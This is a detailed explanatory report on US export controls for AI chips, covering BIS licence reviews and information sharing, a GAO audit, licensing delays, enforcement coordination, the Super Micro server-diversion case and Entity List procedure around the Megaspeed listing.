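The most important documents on the SharePoint site are probably the Bona Fides Information Reports, in which BIS assesses the risk that a foreign party will misuse or divert the goods. Suppose a server maker applies to supply a data-centre company in Malaysia, and BIS discovers that the company's director also runs a trading firm in Shenzhen. BIS puts the report on the SharePoint site, but Energy receives the application through USXPORTS, where BIS does not upload these reports.

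Few people at Defense or Energy can open the site, and getting access for a colleague takes time. Energy officials told GAO they did not always know that a report existed or that someone had requested one, so they might not know to search for it. In the Malaysian example, Energy could recommend approval without learning about the firm in Shenzhen. If its officials knew about the report but could not get it in time, their silence after 30 days would count as no objection.

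The departments' right to ask for missing information does not solve this problem. It mainly covers gaps that the exporter can fill, and the exporter has never seen the BIS report.

Reviewing officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial in order to get more information. The recommendation starts the dispute process, and BIS shares more material with all reviewers before a committee meeting. This takes time, and the officials called it potentially inefficient. It also distorts the record, since a recommendation to deny must cite a legal basis and a reviewer who only wants to read a file has to write down grounds for refusing the licence. Later counts of disagreements between the departments will include some that were really requests for documents.

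The departments did not agree on who should fix the systems. Defense officials said that USXPORTS was supposed to be the official licensing database for every agency, but that BIS used it only to refer cases. BIS said that any new sharing functions in USXPORTS would be Defense's responsibility, and acknowledged that no single system held everything the reviewers needed. It suggested changing CUESS so that documents uploaded there would transfer to USXPORTS, or building a classified portal open to all reviewers. It had asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request to begin modernising its technology. As a smaller fix that would need little new software, BIS could state in each referral whether a report on the buyer exists.

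ECRA supports the reviewers' side of this argument. Its statement of policy says the system must allow "seamless access to and sharing of export control information" among the national security agencies.

GAO measured access to information but did not test whether better access would have changed any decisions. Its description of its methods mentions no sample of licence files. GAO does not identify any application that BIS approved because a reviewer had missed a report, or say how often reviewers missed one. Much of the evidence is what officials at the other departments said about BIS, although BIS conceded the main technical point. Even a fully informed department can recommend denial and be overruled, because a Commerce appointee makes the first ruling on any dispute. The audit provides strong evidence that reviewers work from incomplete files, but it does not show how many chips reached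 China as a result.

### Seven licences with missing conditions

Defense also complained that BIS had removed conditions from licences after the departments had agreed to them through the Operating Committee. Its officials identified seven such licences, for buyers in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. GAO does not say what the goods were, so it is unclear whether any of the licences covered chips. BIS had not told Defense about the removals, which Defense officials discovered when they searched old licences for precedents while reviewing new applications.

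BIS defended its decisions on five of the seven licences by citing a memorandum it had sent to the departments in November 2014. Some exporters had been confused by conditions that repeated rules elsewhere in the EAR, so the memorandum introduced a standard opening statement for every licence that made such conditions unnecessary. BIS said that in three of these cases it had removed conditions that repeated assurances the exporter had already given. In the other two, the conditions concerned items or uses that were not part of the application or did not apply to the transaction. BIS told GAO that it had ultimately imposed conditions on the remaining two licences.

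Defense officials replied that the leaders of both agencies had discussed the memorandum and agreed that it did not let BIS remove conditions without consulting the department that had recommended them. The Defense officials also called the memorandum outdated and confusing, and said it was unclear whether the reviewing agencies had ever accepted its instructions. State and Energy officials agreed that people had misread the guidance.

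BIS may have been right that some of the conditions were redundant. Under the EAR, a licence already covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, though a condition can narrow it further, and a false statement in the application voids the licence. But a written condition can be useful because the exporter must tell the foreign buyer about any condition that applies to the buyer. GAO does not reproduce the conditions, so outsiders cannot judge whether removing them made any shipment riskier. The failure to consult is easier to assess, since Defense may have accepted a sale only because of a condition, and it could not object to a removal it did not know about.

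In 2023, BIS agreed to stop removing conditions that conflicted with the memorandum and to send such cases to the departments for discussion and dispute resolution. GAO doubted that this would be enough. In the seven cases Defense cited, BIS removed the conditions after the dispute process had already taken place. Sending more cases to the committee would also slow licensing.

GAO made four recommendations. It said that BIS should:

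- draw up a long-term workforce plan;
- work with Defense, Energy and State to give them access to all relevant information on each application;
- consult the departments before changing conditions that they have recommended;
- agree on written guidance with them about how to use conditions.

Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations in June 2025, but in December it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still considers all four valid and lists them as open. Commerce may have made some of the changes without reporting them, but GAO has not recorded any.

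### Slower decisions in 2025 and 2026

The audit mostly describes licensing before the upheaval of 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reports that BIS began pausing many licence reviews around February 5 of that year. Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025) reports that thousands of applications were stalled by August, and that one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Two unnamed sources in that article said staff had difficulty getting permission from Kessler's office to attend meetings with other agencies. A Commerce spokesperson said BIS would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raised grave national security questions, and a BIS spokesperson said Kessler was restoring the bureau's integrity.

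The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) own figures show a less dramatic change. The average processing time rose from 38 days in fiscal year 2023 to 60 days in calendar year 2024 and 62 days in 2025, so nearly all of the increase came before Kessler took over in March 2025. BIS also says a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews late in 2025. But it processed about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023, and its average leaves out applications that are still pending, however long they have waited.

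Surveys of exporters suggest some of these waits are long. For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 and received substantive answers from 31. Fifty-six percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Firms that listed China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, against 135 for the others, though there were only seven others. Trade associations distributed the survey, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer it. In another small survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 57 percent complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers.

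Several firms told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final approval stage while BIS staff waited for policy guidance from their leaders. One current and two former BIS employees gave a similar account in WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), saying that Kessler personally screened every application because he feared making a wrong decision. They spoke anonymously and may not know his reasons. Kate Koren, a co-author of the CSIS survey who left BIS in January 2026, instead blames heavy staff turnover and a policy that alternates between protecting technology and promoting sales. Nearly 20 percent of the bureau's staff turned over, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

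If applications are waiting for approval from BIS leadership, giving the Department of Energy access to another database will not speed them up, because the other departments have usually given their views by then. Better access could improve those departments' recommendations, but it would do little about the delay exporters complain about most.

It is also unclear whether the committees that settle disputes still meet regularly. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked BIS whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy were meeting regularly to decide licence disputes. She also asked whether Kessler was reviewing applications himself. If the committees have stopped meeting or rarely meet, reviewers have lost the forum where they obtained information that BIS had not given them.

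Policy can change licensing decisions even when reviewers' access to information stays the same. BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The different lengths of the two periods cannot explain a gap this large. BIS presents the change as the end of "rubber-stamping" and does not attribute it to new information about the companies.

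A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks and on certain licence applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). A bill introduced in April 2026 would require licence decisions within 90 days and quarterly public reports on processing times, according to Congress.wiki's summary, *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also order GAO to audit BIS's licence reviews again. The auditors could begin to test whether access to reports changes the outcome by sampling decided applications and checking which reports each department had seen.

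## How customs, bank, police and intelligence information reaches investigators

A licence review starts when an exporter tells BIS about a planned sale, but smugglers rarely apply for a licence, so investigators have to learn of their shipments from other sources. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's guide to recent chip cases, mentions end-use checks, cargo detentions at ports and whistleblowers as common starting points. Bank reports and intelligence can also start a case, though whoever holds them may not realise that they concern chips.

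### How a case begins

Customs officials have the export declaration, but the exporter writes it and may falsify it. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case over $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said the shipping papers described the chips as goods such as "adapter modules", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Officials can still catch a smuggler by comparing a false declaration with other evidence, such as the contents of the crate. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 705 cargo detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025, across all the items it controls.

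Investigators can also check the paperwork against payments. Hsu's company had almost no assets, and prosecutors said that he funded the purchases with more than $50 million in wire transfers that traced back to China. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a California company founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips in question. According to Morrison Foerster, the complaint alleges that the company named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as the final recipients of its shipments but received about $1 million from a company in China. Customs could see the forwarders and the bank could see the payer, but neither record is very odd by itself, so an official would need both to notice the mismatch. ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

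Banks file far more suspicious activity reports than anyone at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could read, and most are about other crimes. In 2023 FinCEN and BIS issued a joint alert that gave banks a key term to include in any report about suspected evasion of export controls worldwide, so that analysts can search for those reports. The BIS *Export Enforcement* review for 2023 describes the key term as the first of its kind. The term helps only if the bank suspects an export problem, and a transfer from a Hong Kong logistics company to a Texas trading firm can look like ordinary business. Another joint alert that year, on Russia, listed warning signs and nine customs codes for the goods Russia most wanted.

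Tips often come from companies, and BIS has tried to encourage them. Under a 2023 policy, if a company reports someone else's violation and the tip leads to enforcement, BIS will count that in the company's favour if it later breaks the rules itself. Informal contact may have become harder since. Two unnamed sources told Reuters in 2025 that Jeffrey Kessler, soon after taking charge of BIS, urged staff to limit communications with company representatives, Malay Mail reported. BIS has defended his leadership. If the sources are right, the instruction could have reduced both improper lobbying and casual warnings about suspicious customers.

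The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives intelligence partly through software. In 2024 it set up the Commerce Screening System, which compares the foreign parties on every licence application with intelligence holdings. Staff previously did this by hand, according to the bureau's *Export Enforcement* review for 2024. The system cannot screen a sale if nobody applied for a licence. In those cases, an intelligence agency has to recognise that a name would interest BIS and agree to pass it on.

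### Who investigates

Within BIS, analysts in the Office of Enforcement Analysis develop leads, and special agents in the Office of Export Enforcement investigate them and can pursue both criminal and civil cases. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), can investigate violations of every US export control law, including the separate rules on arms. The FBI usually becomes involved through its counterintelligence work. All three agencies need federal prosecutors to bring criminal charges. These prosecutors work in local US attorneys' offices and in the Justice Department's National Security Division.

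A company under investigation may receive an order to preserve documents, then an administrative subpoena and requests to interview staff. Agents sometimes copy whole computers. Civil and criminal investigations often run at the same time, and BIS can settle for a civil penalty if prosecutors cannot prove that the violation was wilful. In 2024 BIS hired its first chief of corporate enforcement to coordinate company cases among its agents, its lawyers and the Justice Department.

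In fiscal year 2025 BIS issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 civil enforcement actions, and its investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies. These totals include cases unrelated to chips, so they are a poor measure of chip enforcement. Those convicted include a heroin and fentanyl dealer whose case involved drones sent to Mexico, and a man who filed false export papers for a stolen-vehicle ring. BIS agents often work on crimes like these, which other agencies also investigate.

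Because of that overlap, one agency can unknowingly disrupt another's investigation. Suppose the FBI is monitoring a broker's messages to identify his customers in China. A BIS officer who doesn't know this visits the broker's warehouse for a routine end-use check. The visit alarms the broker, who stops using his phone, and the FBI loses its best source.

### Two bodies for coordinating investigations

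In November 2010 President Obama ordered the agencies that enforce export controls to coordinate their work through a new Export Enforcement Coordination Center. Homeland Security Investigations supplies its director, and the Justice and Commerce departments supply deputies. According to ICE's *New federal interagency enforcement center opens*, the center's purposes include sharing intelligence across departments. The Department of Homeland Security counts 25 partner agencies from Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, State, Energy, Treasury, Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

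Officials call the center's basic task deconfliction. An agency sends in the names of its targets, and the center checks whether a partner is already investigating any of them. If so, the two agencies can merge their cases, divide the work or agree that one will wait. In the warehouse example, BIS would have known to postpone its visit. But this only works if the FBI has submitted the broker's name and BIS checks it before the visit. The check may miss the broker if he has set up a new company that no one has connected to him.

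The center still appears to be operating. An official catalogue entry, *Export Enforcement Coordination Center*, updated in September 2025, describes it as the government's primary forum for coordinating export enforcement. However, the center rests on an executive order that any president could revoke. *S. 1490*, a Senate bill mainly about sanctions on Russia that Senators Joni Ernst and Richard Blumenthal introduced in April 2025, would write the center into law. The center's value depends on how many conflicts it catches and how quickly, so the number of partners is a poor guide to it.

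The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments launched in 2023, puts agents and prosecutors into joint local teams. BIS, the FBI and HSI supply the agents, and an intelligence group in Washington supports them. Agents from different agencies who work with the same prosecutor are less likely to investigate the same company without knowing about each other's work, and they can find out early whether their evidence would support a charge.

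By the end of 2024, the Strike Force had grown from 14 locations to 17, and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service had joined. It had brought 26 criminal cases involving China, Russia and Iran, 15 of them in 2024. It had also nominated 22 parties for the Entity List over purchases or attempted purchases meant to help China's work on quantum technology. The agencies might have brought some of the criminal cases without a strike force, since they had prosecuted smugglers together for years.

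The Strike Force's present status is unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not credit it with any of the landmark cases the bureau highlights for 2025 and early 2026. The Justice Department also did not mention the Strike Force when announcing the Super Micro charges, although the FBI and BIS investigated that case together. The joint teams may still exist without the name, or the agencies may have gone back to cooperating case by case.

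### How much a second warning adds

Combining sources matters because smuggling is rare compared with lawful trade. Suppose, for illustration, that one consignment in 10,000 is illicit, and that customs screening flags 90 percent of illicit consignments and 1 percent of lawful ones. Only about 0.9 percent of flagged consignments would then be illicit.

Suppose that 100 of a million consignments are illicit. Customs flags 90 of the illicit ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 lawful ones, so only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or about 0.9 percent, are correct. Banks then examine the payments for the same consignments, with the same detection and false-alarm rates. If their errors are independent of customs' errors, they will flag 81 of the 90 illicit consignments that customs flagged and about 100 of the 9,999 lawful ones. A consignment flagged by both therefore has about a 45 percent chance of being illicit.

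| Illustrative group | Illicit | Lawful | Chance that a consignment is illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consignments | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by customs | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by customs and banks, with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Flagged by customs and banks, with half of customs' false alarms repeated | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The second flag also reduces the number of flagged consignments from 10,089 to 181. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, enough to visit the buyers in all 181 but not in all 10,089. However, an agency that acted only on double flags would miss 19 of the 100 illicit consignments, because those lack one or both flags.

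An investigator who assumes that customs and the banks make independent errors would put the chance that a double flag is right at 45 percent. If the banks repeat half of customs' false alarms, the chance is only 1.6 percent, as the last row of the table shows.

These sources often contain the same errors. Customs analysts and bank staff use similar official lists of warning signs, such as a new company, a route through Singapore or a payment from a third party. Both could therefore flag an honest start-up that buys servers through a Singapore distributor with its parent company's money. Sometimes one warning causes another. An agent's subpoena may prompt a bank to file a suspicious activity report, which a second agency then treats as independent evidence. A rival company might also send the same tip to BIS and the FBI.

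Agencies could often avoid counting the same evidence twice by recording where each suspicion came from. Secrecy makes this harder, because when an intelligence agency removes the source from a report, investigators may be unable to tell whether a second report is based on the same intercepted call.

Reassuring evidence can have a common source too. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set out dummy servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. If both visits had gone as the conspirators allegedly planned, the government could have had two clean results based on some of the same dummy servers.

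### The Super Micro case

The Super Micro investigation "began as an export enforcement case" at BIS, a former law enforcement official told CBS News for *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. The official said the agents brought in a partner because they were stuck. The public account of the case leaves out what first made BIS suspicious, so it is impossible to tell whether it was a customs record, a tip or a piece of intelligence.

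It is also unclear how much of the case the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handed over. BIS calls its Office of Export Enforcement the "co-lead investigative agency", and the Justice Department credits the FBI, BIS and its own National Security Division, so BIS seems to have kept a large role after the FBI joined. The FBI's involvement alone is not a sign of obstruction, since its counterintelligence agents would be natural partners in a case about billions of dollars' worth of AI servers going to China.

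The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* in The Indian Express. False records allegedly named the Southeast Asian buyer as the end user. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The Commerce inspection for which the group allegedly prepared dummy servers came about seven months later, in December. Security cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial numbers.

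A 2024 inquiry led by a member of Super Micro's board reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. The alleged smuggling was under way at the time, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). A review of 11 sales could easily have missed it, particularly if the paperwork for each sale looked complete.

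In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Supermicro's co-founder, pleaded not guilty and has since left the board. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", also pleaded not guilty at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty*. On October 8 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, under a deal with prosecutors. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the court will sentence him in September 2027. The third man, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan, has not appeared in court.

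Sun's plea is strong evidence that some servers were diverted, but it does not prove what Liaw knew. Liaw's trial was postponed from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed documents from Super Micro. The lawyer argued that the documents could help the defence.

Super Micro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), published the day prosecutors announced the charges, the company said it had been cooperating with the investigation. A second board inquiry, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. The finding about sales is compatible with Sun's guilty plea, because the company's books listed the firm in Southeast Asia as the buyer. But the company released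 few details, and the government's investigation has continued.

### The claims about stalled cases

In December 2026 CBS News reported that Commerce investigators were so frustrated by interference in 2025 that they began taking cases on Nvidia chips to the FBI. It interviewed four people who knew about the department's internal decisions and asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". The four people claimed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler had regularly obstructed inquiries into foreign companies suspected of selling chips to China.

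One source said that there had been "50 or 60 investigations" and that they were cut back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including chief executive Jensen Huang and chief counsel Tim Teter. Another said the department had opened cases on some high-volume exporters, but that these "just went away". The sources said that sending leads to the FBI was unusual, and that some of those leads had grown into cases over billions of dollars' worth of chips.

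A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation that Lutnick had interfered in cases "completely false". Nvidia and Commerce Department officials did not respond to CBS's request for comment. Huang told House lawmakers the same week that he knew of no export control violations involving Nvidia's chips.

Former officials had given CBS News a similar account a month earlier, in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. One said that the agency's own officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that directors did nothing about it. That article also relied on four anonymous people, who may include some of the same sources, so the two reports should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

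The sources agree on the general pattern, and Super Micro is at least one case that began at BIS and reached court with the FBI's help. The rest is hard to check because only one person gave the figure of 50 or 60, and CBS did not identify most of the cases. Supervisors sometimes have good reasons to close a case, such as weak evidence or a sale that turns out to have been legal. The bureau's higher penalty and indictment totals for 2025 do not show whether chip cases stalled, because the totals cover all goods and stalled chip cases would barely affect them.

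If the account is accurate, it describes a different problem from the missing records and withheld names that hamper other investigations. An agent who lacks information does not know, for example, that the buyer's money came from China or that another agency is watching the same warehouse, and access to a file could change what the agent does next. When a superior blocks a case by refusing to approve a subpoena, a penalty or a referral to prosecutors, the agent already has the evidence, so access to another database would not help.

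The claim that BIS staff had trouble getting permission to attend meetings with other agencies belongs to the first type, and the officers' findings in Southeast Asia, as the former official described them, belong to the second. One can lead to the other, since an official who wants to stop a case could keep its investigators away from colleagues who might take it up.

Internal records could show which problem BIS had, since they should include when an agent asked for each subpoena or referral, who refused it and why. Congress may get some answers sooner. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not attend a public hearing on December 17, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon Thrown Under the Bus by His Own Team*.

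Taking a lead to the FBI can rescue a criminal case, but the FBI cannot impose a licence requirement on a suspicious customer or a civil penalty on an exporter, as BIS can. Grand jury secrecy can also keep the FBI's evidence out of BIS's licence decisions. Chip shipments may continue while prosecutors build their case, unless Commerce officials are willing to act on what their own agents found.

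## How intelligence becomes a blacklisting or a warning to a company

Commerce can use the Entity List to restrict sales to a suspected smuggler long before prosecutors can prove a crime. The End-User Review Committee can list a party if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts, that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. In November 2026, BIS listed the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six other companies, citing a "significant risk" that they were involved or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion took place.

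### From a proposal to a published rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an annex to the Export Administration Regulations, sets out the procedure for adding a name to the blacklist. A Commerce official chairs the committee that votes on additions, and State, Defense and Energy have permanent seats. Any participating agency can propose a name to the chair, who circulates the proposal to the other members. They must vote within 30 days of its circulation unless they all agree to postpone. Intelligence agencies have no seat, so the CIA would have to persuade a member to sponsor a name.

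Suppose Defense learns from an intercepted call that a Malaysian data-centre company is sending servers to Shenzhen. Defense can write a classified proposal, which members with the right clearances can read if the originator agrees, so a vote can take place even though the source is secret.

Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous one. If only the four permanent members vote, three votes are enough to add a company. A tie automatically sends the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and any agency that disagrees with the result of a vote can also appeal there. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board and then the president, on the same timetable as licence disputes. A proposal contested at every level should therefore reach the president within 67 days of the chair circulating it.

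A decision by the committee or a higher body counts as clearance to publish from every member, including those who voted against it. The chair passes the decision to BIS, which drafts the rule and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

A listed company can ask the chair in writing to remove its name. The members vote on the request under the same deadlines, and a single agency can block it. The reply must state the decision and that it is final, but it need not give reasons. Some companies are removed from the list. In November 2025, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) removed one entity in China after reviewing additional information.

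### What it means to have the pen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on CNBC in November 2026 that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to the Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

The procedure sets deadlines for the vote and the appeals, but not for the steps before and after, which Commerce controls. The 30 days begin only when the chair circulates a proposal, and the procedure does not limit how long the chair can take to do so. It also sets no deadline for BIS to publish an addition that the committee has approved. A proposal can therefore have the support of most agencies, or even win the vote, without ever restricting a sale.

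The right of appeal does not help much when an agency wins a vote and then has to wait for the rule. An agency that loses a vote can take the case to the president within weeks, but one that wins has no adverse outcome to appeal, so it has to press Commerce or the White House informally.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the committee had approved more than 100 companies for blacklisting in 2025 but Commerce had not published the listings, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). The companies included DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, and CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips.

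Bessent's department, the Treasury, has an uncertain position on the committee. It takes part "where appropriate", but the supplement does not define the phrase or specify who decides when it applies. An FAQ answer on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website does not list Treasury as a member. The US Trade Representative has no seat.

Whether Megaspeed's opponents had enough votes to list the company depends on whether Treasury took part. If it did, Treasury, State and Defense would have had three of five votes, which is enough. If it did not, State and Defense would have had two of four and would have needed Energy, which Bessent did not mention. He also did not say whether the committee had voted. His remarks are good evidence that several departments wanted action, but they do not establish that the committee had approved it.

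### Giving public reasons for a secret suspicion

The list is useful because it is public. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) set up the removal procedure, it described the list as notice to the public of the identity of certain parties. A server maker in Texas can check a customer's name against it without access to intelligence.

The published reason can be very short. In the Megaspeed rule, one sentence about risk covered all seven companies. But even a notice without details has to name the company, which can be enough to expose the source. An originator may therefore let the committee read a report but refuse to let Commerce act on it publicly.

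A listed company may sue, as YMTC has, which gives government lawyers another reason to want facts they can disclose. A lawyer at Commerce would feel safer with a file the department could show to a judge, and perhaps to the company.

In the Malaysian example, BIS might find trade records showing that the company had imported 400 servers and electricity records showing that its building could power only 100. Those facts would give the committee reasonable cause for suspicion even without the intercepted call. They would also be more useful to the Malaysian government, which might otherwise have to take an American accusation on trust.

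Collecting these records also helps BIS get the names right. The Megaspeed rule places three of the seven companies in Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry said only two of the seven were Malaysian, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The third, PT Megaspeed International, has the prefix "PT", which Indonesian companies normally use. A company can have an address in one country and be registered in another, so the rule is not necessarily wrong. But an exporter or customs officer matching a name on an order needs to know which company BIS means.

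### When Commerce asks for more evidence

A request for more evidence can be a reasonable check on a weak proposal. Most American suppliers will stop selling to a company once it is listed, and an error is hard to correct because removal takes a unanimous vote. Some accusations also start with competitors, as YMTC claims happened in its case. The NextShark article reports that Alibaba called the November listing of its Singapore unit Apex Enterprise Solutions "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Outsiders cannot judge that denial, because BIS has published only the sentence about risk.

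The same request can also be a way to avoid a decision. Once the chair has circulated a proposal, a single member can insist on a vote within 30 days, so questions can't delay it for long. Before that, Commerce can keep asking for more information without triggering the 30-day deadline. It could also question the evidence again after the vote, before the rule is published.

The two kinds of request may look alike to outsiders, particularly when the evidence is secret. Commerce might ask for a fact it could publish, and the intelligence agency might answer that publishing the only such fact would expose its source. The company would then keep buying chips, even though both agencies could be acting in good faith.

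The wording of a request can suggest its purpose. If Commerce asks whether two companies share a director, someone can look up the answer, and Commerce can say in advance whether it would be enough. But no particular document will satisfy a request that asks only for a stronger case. A written record of each request, when Commerce got an answer and what it asked for next would help an auditor distinguish the two kinds of request. Under the risk standard, an official who demands proof that chips reached China is asking for more than the regulation requires.

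### Warnings that do not put a company on the Entity List

BIS can warn suppliers without waiting for a public listing. If the committee decides to inform a party individually, its chair prepares an "is informed" letter, which a senior BIS official signs. BIS can also send such letters in other circumstances. In urgent cases, it can inform a company orally and follow up in writing.

An "is informed" letter is binding. BIS might use one to tell a server maker that it now needs a licence for any sale to the Malaysian data-centre company, and shipping without a licence would then violate the EAR. BIS does not normally publish these letters, but recipients may. Nvidia told its investors in 2022 and 2025 that the US government had imposed new licence requirements on its chips through such letters.

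A red-flag letter warns a company that one of its customers may be diverting goods and asks it to take more care, but doesn't create a licence requirement. The letter still has some legal force, because under the EAR a company can "know" about a violation if it is aware of a high probability that one will occur. A supplier that ships after such a letter without resolving the suspicion will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know. BIS can send a letter with less evidence than a listing would require, and it doesn't have to tell the supplier where the suspicion came from.

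The Unverified List is public, but a listing means only that BIS could not confirm a foreign party's legitimacy, usually because it could not complete an end-use check for reasons outside the US government's control. Exporters generally cannot use licence exceptions for a party on this list. If a sale needs no licence, they must file an export declaration and get a signed statement from the buyer about how it will use the goods.

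The Unverified List avoids the problem of secret evidence, since BIS only has to say that it could not verify the buyer. For the same reason, it does not suit a smuggler who lets inspectors in. BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. A company that passes a check by displaying dummy servers would not belong on the list either.

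| Measure | Who sees it | What it requires of suppliers | What competitors and allied governments do not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | The recipient, unless it tells others | The recipient must get a licence for the item, destination or customer in the letter | That the requirement exists, and whom or what it covers |
| Red-flag letter | The recipient, unless it tells others | No new licence requirement, but the recipient should resolve the suspicion before shipping | That BIS suspects the customer |
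| Unverified List | Everyone | A buyer's statement for sales that need no licence, an export declaration, and generally no licence exceptions | Why BIS wanted to check the buyer, and any intelligence about it |
| Entity List | Everyone | A licence for the items specified, which BIS usually refuses | The evidence behind the published reason |

A private letter covers only one supplier. If the server maker in Texas stops selling to the Malaysian company, that company can place the same order with a rival that has not received a letter. The firm that obeyed the letter then loses a customer, though the rival has done nothing wrong. BIS can write to every large supplier, but distributors abroad are harder to find, and each additional letter makes the suspect more likely to learn that it is under suspicion.

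Nvidia's own decision to stop supplying Megaspeed had the same weakness. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told lawmakers that he may not have informed customers in Southeast Asia of the decision, according to a House committee summary reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Some of those customers may therefore have kept selling equipment containing Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. The summary dates the decision to October 2025, but the Commerce and Justice departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. A public listing at either time would have warned those customers too.

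Foreign governments can also act on a public listing, unlike a letter they have never seen. NextShark reports that after BIS listed Megaspeed, Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. American officials could have given Malaysia the names privately, but would have needed the originator's consent to share any name that came from intelligence.

### The gap in listings

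BIS added no company to the Entity List for more than 13 months before it listed Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren dated the last addition to October 9, 2025, according to Freedom Bunker, and the Megaspeed rule came out on November 23, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published additions in September and October 2025, which rules out the 18-month gap, starting around May 2025, that sources described to CBS News.

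In June 2026, when the shorter gap had lasted about eight months, Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that it was already the longest in more than a decade, The Straits Times reported. Smugglers can set up new companies quickly, and Luck compared listing them to whack-a-mole.

Commerce has not directly explained the gap. When Reuters asked why it had published no additions, BIS replied that it used "many policy and enforcement tools", including the Entity List, every day. BIS does have other tools, and its penalties and indictments rose in 2025, but most of those tools do not give suppliers worldwide notice of whom to avoid.

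Several people told Reuters that Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said the gap showed that trade policy was overshadowing "a critical national security tool". In May 2025, the Financial Times had already reported that some officials thought listing CXMT and other chipmakers could upset trade talks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration could add CXMT and other Chinese chipmakers*.

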